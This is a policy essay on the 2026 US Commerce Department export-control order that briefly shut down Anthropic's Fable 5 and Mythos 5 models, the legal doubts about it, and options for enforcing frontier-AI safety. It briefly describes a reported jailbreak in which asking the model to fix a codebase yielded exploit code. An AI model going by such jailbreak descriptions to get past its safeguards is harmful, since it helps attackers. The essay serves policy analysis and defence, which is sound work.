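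### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a measure. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the testing process, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

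Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had considered going further. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft in May gave the government 90 days, and that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

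Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

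Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer in a suit over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained blocked until June 30, when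 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Public access returned on July 1.

### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. The company undertook to:

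- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them;
- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new protections for testing;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

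Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement made the service somewhat worse for users.

These undertakings carry a sanction, unlike the accord that Anthropic and others signed at the White House in September. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. The exact terms are secret, and the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is close to a breach, and Anthropic itself may not be sure.

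### How access to a model became an export

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named item now needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has regularly sent such letters to chip companies to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first, so it can act the same day.

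The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

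To apply these powers to someone using Fable 5, the government has to make three steps:

1. The model is an item that export law covers. The regulations cover software and also "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify that other item.
2. Giving someone access to the model is an export. Sending an item abroad obviously qualifies. Inside the United States, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national is a "deemed export", which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. By this route an export order can reach a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.
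3. The export creates the kind of risk that the cited provision covers.

The second step is the weakest. Someone who uses a hosted model sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

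Lawyers have considered three things the government might claim to be controlling.

| Controlled item | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the weights | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | The letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular outputs |
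| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS had treated remote use as a service outside its control |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the government's legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He suggests that an output could itself be "technology" if it contains information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool. To justify a blanket ban, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such outputs. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

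*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written with the letter in hand, is more sceptical. It considers the argument that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

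The order's geographic scope is another problem. The military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to a hospital in Britain and an intelligence officer in China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the claimed risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending a licence requirement on these grounds to every foreign person worldwide.

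Other legal routes also had difficulties. The Biden administration had put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on the control list and publish the technical features that concern it. Other developers could then at least have judged whether the controls applied to their models.

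Judging by the published arguments, the government has a strong case for applying export controls to the models' weights but a weak one for applying them to ordinary use. The order affected the public almost entirely through its limits on ordinary use.

### Why no court decided the question

Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that the decision was unreasonable or badly explained isn't enough.

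Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its central claim, that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. The suit therefore produced no ruling against BIS's legal theory, and BIS can use it again.

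Anthropic could also have applied for the "individually-validated license" that the letter required. This might work for a few dozen companies but would hardly work for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The security dispute

The government has not published its evidence. The fullest account of its case, reported by Rozenshtein, comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of the government and Anthropic demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

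Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the order's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

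Anthropic reported on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail less favourable to the company. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic also reports that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, that assessment includes the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

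Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 outside security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by iTnews.

An official who learns on a Friday that a new model has written exploit code can't know by evening how far the technique extends, so a restriction lasting a few days would be defensible. An 18-day restriction is harder to justify when weaker models that anyone could still use produced the same code.

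Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on added ability and range of attacks. It might score fairly high on ease, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. The government could reasonably want its own experts to set the scores, because developers have an incentive to score jailbreaks of their own models low.

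### Whether the order was political leverage

Anthropic was in conflict with the administration before the June order. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein writes that Anthropic could at worst see the order as another step in a vindictive campaign, and notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also describes speculation that the government was targeting the company.

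This evidence is circumstantial. BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). The original warning came from one of Anthropic's main investors, which had little reason to want the company punished. Within two weeks, the administration had also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to hold back a model. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes that request to show that Anthropic had not been singled out.

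OpenAI, though, received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after its launch. Sacks would say Anthropic was treated differently because it had refused to cooperate. Without published reasons, outsiders can't rule out either explanation, and the government should expect people to suspect its motives when it acts in secret against a company it is publicly fighting.

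### The order as a piece of enforcement

The Commerce Department acted three days after the launch, and the models were offline within hours. No other tool in US law has worked this quickly against a frontier model. The EU, by comparison, must normally give the provider a chance to respond before it withdraws a model.

The order was also poorly targeted. It was worded to restrict foreigners but cut off Americans as well. Rozenshtein points out that a control on access by foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5 and only vetted partners had Mythos 5. Those partners were using it to defend their own systems, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities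 of US allies. Demanding that Anthropic block the technique within a few days would have dealt with the known problem and done far less harm. Sacks maintains that the administration had tried something like this, but no published document shows what it asked for or how long it gave the company.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on these points. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks for the technical evaluations behind the decision. It also asks whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. A regulator should be able to answer these questions before it acts, in a classified annex if necessary.

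Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an is-informed letter. The four members, however, had asked about the requirements of the emerging-technology provision, on which the letter also relied. They read that provision as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control. Kessler's answer may be correct for the military-intelligence ground, but the emerging-technology ground may still lack the required process.

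Neither Lutnick, in his letter as reported, nor Sacks, in his account, accused Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment. The company's own policy sets no threshold for hacking ability. A false-statement case would also have been weak, because Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is right, Anthropic lost the model despite having done roughly what developers are asked to do under the executive order.

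The order was therefore an emergency measure against a suspected danger. Keeping its safety promises had not protected Anthropic, so the order gave other developers little reason to keep theirs and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

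Administration officials then began deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these early users themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases.

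By August 3, officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. The White House arranged to discuss it with companies the next day but gave the public no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House still had not published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

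According to the Japanese technology column クラウド Watch, in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), the review leaves out models whose weights the developer publishes. This exclusion would matter a great deal because nobody can recall published weights, whereas the government could still switch off the models it does review.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, because the administration sets the standard that a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and in effect decides when the public may have it. He says OpenAI's cooperation doesn't show that the system is voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive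 order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The administration itself provided the best evidence for this view. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if a company ignores the route in the executive order. Because an official has backed the scheme with that threat, it is voluntary only in a narrow legal sense.

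The administration rejects the label. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, since oversight would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The administration can cite the disclaimer in section 3(c) and the absence of any rule requiring developers to submit a model or wait for an answer. Kessler expects the government to write more rules for frontier releases but told the House that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

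On the facts so far, the critics are right about the effect, at least for the two companies involved. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes a licensing system tolerable to the people it regulates: a published standard, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a remark to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the framework is unpublished.

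Conner and Anthropic both accept that the government should have some power to block models. Conner acknowledges that another administration might have restricted the same models, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

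When the June order came out, Just Security published an argument that the courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a statute. That argument may still be right about the law, but a developer would have to defy the government to prove it. The developer would risk an order like the one of June 12, which could keep its newest model offline until a judge ruled.

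## Choosing and combining the enforcement tools

Designers of an enforcement scheme should first decide which failure it has to prevent, because a tool that stops one failure can be useless against another. The June 2026 order took two models offline within hours, but such an order would be a poor response to a company that lied about a test of a harmless model.

A company may promise so little in its safety framework that it can follow the framework and still release a dangerous model. A fine for breaking the framework doesn't help in that case, and a larger fine may lead companies to promise less. The legislature has to set a minimum standard, or let an agency set one, and attach penalties to it.

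If a company broke an adequate promise, the natural tool is a civil penalty. The penalty works better with an order that the company restore the missing safeguard and give up the profits.

If the company concealed a fact, such as a failed test, the authority needs false-statement liability and a way to get the records. Concealment often hides a broken promise, which an investigation into the concealment may well uncover too.

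If a dangerous model is already in use, someone has to restrict it while legal proceedings continue. The company can do this itself, but if it doesn't, the government needs the power to block the model. The government may need that power even if the company has kept all its commitments.

If one event involves all four failures, the authority should limit the danger and secure the records before it considers punishment, since a fine is almost as effective if imposed a few months later.

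### The four tools compared

False-statement liability has its own column here, although it is a kind of government penalty, because it requires different evidence.

| | Company release gate | Civil penalty | False-statement liability | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same day | Months or years | Months or years | Hours to months |
| Evidence needed | The company's own tests, or just a suspicion | Proof that the company broke a legal duty | The statement, and records that contradict it | From a suspicion to a full evaluation, depending on the law |
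| Size of sanction | Lost or delayed sales | $1 million per violation in California, 3% of turnover in the EU | From $2,500 per violation, sometimes plus profits | Loss of the product |
| Cost of a mistaken decision | A needless delay, or a dangerous release | An undeserved fine, and vaguer promises afterwards | An undeserved fine, and less disclosure afterwards | Users lose a safe model, or keep a dangerous one |
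| Reversibility | Easy, including when the company should hold firm | A court can return the money | A court can return the money, but reputations recover slowly | Access can return, but lost work and customers may not |
| Reach over internal deployment | Only if the framework covers it | Only if the law or framework covers it | Only what the company says about it | Usually little, though a judge can restrict testing |
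| Reach over open weights | Full before publication, none after | Can punish the developer but not recall copies | Can punish false claims but not recall copies | Strong before publication, weak after |
| Exposure to political misuse | Low, though commercial pressure is high | Moderate, since an elected official often chooses the cases | Moderate, for the same reason | High, especially without published reasons |

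The quick tools need the least evidence, so they will produce more mistakes. A sensible scheme limits the harm from those mistakes by keeping each use of these tools narrow and brief.

### Setting rules before harm or claiming damages after it

A government can control a dangerous activity by setting rules in advance or by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

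Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses most of this in a formula. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a company can't pay more than its assets, *y*, and it faces a lawsuit only with probability *q*. A company that cares only about its own costs will therefore minimise

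*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, and its developer has $100 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being successfully sued afterwards. If the disaster happened, the developer's expected liability would be $50 billion, a twentieth of the harm. A safeguard that lowered the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the developer would not buy it just to avoid damages.

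Firms as well as individuals can be "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay what they owe (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) lists some responses: safety regulation, criminal liability, minimum asset requirements, and liability for whoever has some control over the party that can't pay. An asset requirement can't solve the problem for a trillion-dollar liability, because no developer can set aside that much.

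In Shavell's model, rules alone are best if the company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough. Liability alone is best if the company can always pay and always faces a suit. In between, the government should use both, and it can make the rules slightly less strict because liability leads the riskiest companies to exceed them. For catastrophic harm, a regulator can't count on liability to have this effect, so it should set the rules as if nobody would pay damages.

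Rules also have a weakness, because the regulator may not know enough. In the model, it can't tell which companies are more dangerous, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safest and too lenient for the most dangerous. This is a serious problem with frontier models, because their developers know far more about them than officials do. But the government may know things that developers don't, such as which foreign groups are planning attacks. Shavell extends the model to cover such cases, which give officials a good reason to share what they know when they set a standard.

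A fine for skipping a required test belongs with the rules because the authority can impose it without waiting for harm. The fine has to exceed what the company gains from the breach, adjusted for the chance of getting caught, but it doesn't have to match the harm. A large developer can usually pay that much.

### Escalating sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators do best when they begin with persuasion and hold increasingly severe sanctions in reserve. In their example, persuasion is followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. They draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

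A single drastic power doesn't achieve this. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air, it can use that power only for the most extraordinary offences, and the stations know it. Small fines alone don't achieve it either. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the US workplace safety agency for constantly imposing petty fines with no serious penalty to back them up, which destroyed cooperation without deterring anyone.

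In the United States, California can fine a frontier AI developer $1 million under SB 53, and the Commerce Department can try to shut a model down, but there is little in between apart from a lawsuit under older laws.

The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive rather than conclusive. In his fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Braithwaite found that managers sometimes cared most about money and sometimes about doing their job responsibly. Treating the responsible ones as cheats made them less cooperative. The book also cites a wartime American price-control official's estimate that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but the study's data could not show whether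 those regulators got better results.

If the possible harm exceeds anything a company can pay, the top of the enforcement pyramid has to be a power to stop the activity. A company that is risking its existence already stands to lose everything it has, so a larger fine won't deter it. Ayres and Braithwaite reach a similar conclusion about irrational companies, which fines also don't deter.

The regulator also can't always start with persuasion, the mildest tool, because a dishonest company would then get away with its first breach. That is tolerable if the result is that a nursing home is badly run for another month, but not if the breach could help someone start a pandemic. For the most dangerous models, the regulator should be able to restrict the model first and negotiate afterwards.

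### Requiring companies to plan

SB 53 requires developers to write their own safety plans and follow them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied this approach in food safety, chemical plants and pollution control. They found it most useful when companies differ too much for one technical rule and the government can't easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI because methods change every few months and nobody can directly measure how much a model has raised the risk of a catastrophe.

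Coglianese and Lazer also explain why it can be a mistake to enforce only the plans that companies choose to make. A company might have a 10% chance of discovering, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the company, so it will plan if that costs less. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the company will prefer not to plan.

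If a test result can oblige a frontier developer to delay a valuable product, the developer has a reason to test less or to hide what it finds. The law therefore has to require the tests as well as the response to them, and a regulator has to be able to judge both.

Officials may find it difficult to assess companies' safety plans even in an old industry. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit that found the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to assess the plants' plans for controlling microbes. The department also set limits for bacteria such as salmonella and tested samples. A minimum standard for blocking dangerous requests could play a similar role for AI models.

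Another choice is whether the regulator approves each plan in advance. Canada does this for fish processors, while the US food regulator, which has fewer resources, checks their plans later. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator would have the resources to approve their frameworks in advance. It could reject a weak commitment at that stage without approving every model.

When a company could cause more harm than its assets would cover, it would pay for only part of the damage from a bad plan, so it has too little reason to plan well or to carry out an expensive plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the government then has to enforce both planning and implementation. A scheme that collects frameworks but rarely checks them doesn't enforce either planning or implementation.

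### An invented breach, day by day

Tarn is a fictional Californian developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. It sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In its framework, Tarn promises not to release a model with dangerous hacking ability until its monitor blocks at least 95% of dangerous hacking requests in tests.

In 2027 Tarn finishes such a model, but the monitor blocks only 80%. The chief executive releases it anyway to get ahead of a rival, planning to fix the monitor within 60 days. The head start is worth $2 million a day, or $120 million in all. Tarn states in its transparency report that every safeguard its framework requires is working.

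| Day | What happens | Who knows about the weak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | Safety staff measure the 80% and advise against release | Safety staff and the chief executive |
| 0 | Tarn releases the model and publishes the false report | The same people |
| 12 | A safety engineer tells California's attorney general | The state as well |
| 26 | Criminals use the model to break into a Belgian logistics company, causing $30 million in damage | Nobody new |
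| 29 | Tarn finds the criminals' requests in its logs | Nobody new |
| 34 | Tarn reports the attack to the EU's AI Office, on the last day the Code allows | The European Commission suspects it |
| 40 | Outside researchers publish tests in which the monitor misses one request in five | Everyone |
| 60 | Tarn finishes the monitor, and it passes | Everyone |

Tarn owes California no incident report, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion.

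Tarn's release gate produced the right advice a week before the release, but the chief executive ignored it. A board with the power to reverse that decision could have stopped the release if someone had told its members. Tarn can still switch off the model's hacking functions at any time after day 0, but under its own rules the same chief executive makes that decision.

The attorney general can begin a civil penalty case on day 12 with a witness whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. Getting the records will take weeks, and a judgment could take more than a year. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, and Tarn's head start earns it that much in 12 hours. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million, five times Tarn's total gain. But the Commission suspects nothing until day 34 and must give Tarn at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before fining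 it. Meanwhile, the model stays on sale with a weak monitor.

A false-statement case against Tarn would be stronger than most because the test from day −7 contradicts the transparency report. The chief executive had seen the test result, so the good-faith exception wouldn't help. The case would be harder to prove if Tarn had said nothing specific about the monitor. SB 53 allows another $1 million for the statement, and the state could also seek the profits under the Unfair Competition Law. Even a complete victory would not repair the monitor or compensate the logistics company, which would have to sue for its own loss.

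Governments could also try to block the model in three ways:

- A California judge could order Tarn to disable the hacking functions, perhaps within a few weeks of the engineer's report. The state would first need enough evidence to persuade the judge.
- The European Commission could act after Tarn's report on day 34. If it had to allow the normal ten working days for comments, it could not restrict the model before day 48. An urgent measure could come sooner, but only in the EU.
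- The Commerce Department could send Tarn an export-control letter within hours of learning about the problem. Unless California shared the engineer's report, that would be day 40. The letter might take the model away from every customer, and its legal basis would be as doubtful as it was in June 2026.

The injunction fits this breach best because it could remove the dangerous function and leave the rest of the model running. None of the three would punish Tarn or show why its release gate failed.

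Two changes to the story would make the outcome worse. If Tarn had published the model's weights on day 0, anyone could have removed the monitor, and every later measure would have come too late for the existing copies. If Tarn had used the model only inside the company, no outside customers or researchers could have noticed a problem, and the state would have depended almost entirely on the engineer.

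### The same breach under a combined scheme

Under a better scheme, the law would set a minimum standard for safeguards. Before a model's release, a senior executive would have to sign a certificate that each required safeguard works, with the test results attached. The authority would receive the certificate but would not have to approve it. It could then move through the following steps, with illustrative deadlines.

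| Step | Trigger | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | An employee's report, an incident report or an outside test gives reason to doubt a safeguard | Demands the test records within five days |
| Correction notice | The records show a safeguard below the promised or minimum level | Gives the developer seven days to repair it or disable the function it protects |
| Fine | The developer knew about the shortfall before release, or misses the repair deadline | Charges a daily fine larger than the daily gain, counted from the release |
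| Restriction | The safeguard protects against severe harm, and the developer has hidden the shortfall or missed the deadline | Orders the developer to disable the dangerous function for 14 days, after which only a judge can extend the order |
| Withdrawal | The developer evades the restriction, or disabling one function can't contain the danger | Takes the model offline, subject to a court hearing within seven days |

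The authority needs more evidence for actions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. An inquiry based on a false alarm wastes a few days of staff time, so a reasonable doubt is enough to begin one. Withdrawing a model can hurt thousands of customers, so the authority needs much more evidence, and a judge has to review the decision quickly.

The authority could skip the lower steps if there were credible evidence that the model could contribute to a harm larger than any developer could pay for, or if a developer were about to publish the weights of a model with a missing safeguard. In either case, a warning and a fine could come too late. The authority would also have to move back down the steps, ending the restriction and the daily fine once an independent test showed that the safeguard worked.

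Under this scheme, Tarn's chief executive would have to attach the 80% result to the certificate or falsify it. Many executives would delay the release instead, especially if signing a false certificate were a crime. Suppose Tarn's chief executive signs a false one. The engineer reports on day 12, and the authority demands the records on day 13 and receives them on day 18. Tarn knew about the shortfall and hid it, so the authority can impose a fine and a restriction together. On day 19 it orders Tarn to disable the hacking functions, a week before the criminals would have used them.

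With a daily fine of $5 million, Tarn would owe $95 million for the 19 days, compared with a gain of $38 million. Even if the authority caught only half of such breaches, the expected fine of $47.5 million would exceed the gain.

The result depends heavily on the engineer's report. Without it, the inquiry would not begin until day 34, when Tarn reported the attack. If the authority demanded the records the next day, it would get them on day 40 and could restrict the model on day 41, which is 19 days before Tarn finished its repair but 15 days after the attack. To find breaches earlier without an informant, the authority would have to retest a random selection of safeguards itself.

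The scheme would also need skilled staff, and it would give officials a power they could abuse. Published conditions for using the power, written reasons and quick court review would make abuse harder to hide. No American agency has powers like these now. The European Commission comes closest, but it has no fixed timetable for moving from a request for information to a restriction.

Legislators may resist the more severe measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown duty in SB 1047. An order to disable one function for two weeks is milder and might attract less opposition.

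### The main policy positions

The White House favours voluntary commitments, as the June executive order and the September accord show. It wants American companies to stay ahead of China and sees heavy regulation as an obstacle. CSIS notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies like voluntary commitments because they can adapt them to their own products. Frazier and Thierer make a related argument in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly state rules will derail American innovation, though someone can oppose state rules and still want federal ones.

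One objection to voluntary promises is that a company can ignore them with little penalty. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberterrorism. Defenders can reply that companies care about their reputations. Braithwaite's fieldwork gives them some support, since nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted. But an AI company that keeps a promise may have to hold back its main product while a rival sells one, a much larger sacrifice than a nursing home makes by hiring another nurse. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves think persuasion works best when regulators can also impose a serious sanction.

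Supporters of a transparency-first approach would require companies to publish and follow their safety frameworks before the state sets detailed standards. John Bailey of AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later rules. Anthropic has proposed a transparency framework for legislators to adopt. This approach is also easier to pass, since CSIS finds that the more modest state bills became law while the most demanding failed.

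The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use, even if the risk is substantial. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* instead says the law's catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The advocacy group's reading is closer to the text, which sets no general standard of care.

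The best reply is that a state can strengthen a transparency law once it has learned more. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this for states such as California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It argues that Congress moves too slowly for this, so a federal law should let an agency update the rules. Starting with transparency is therefore reasonable for a state that keeps legislating, but it would be risky in a federal law that also stopped states from going further.

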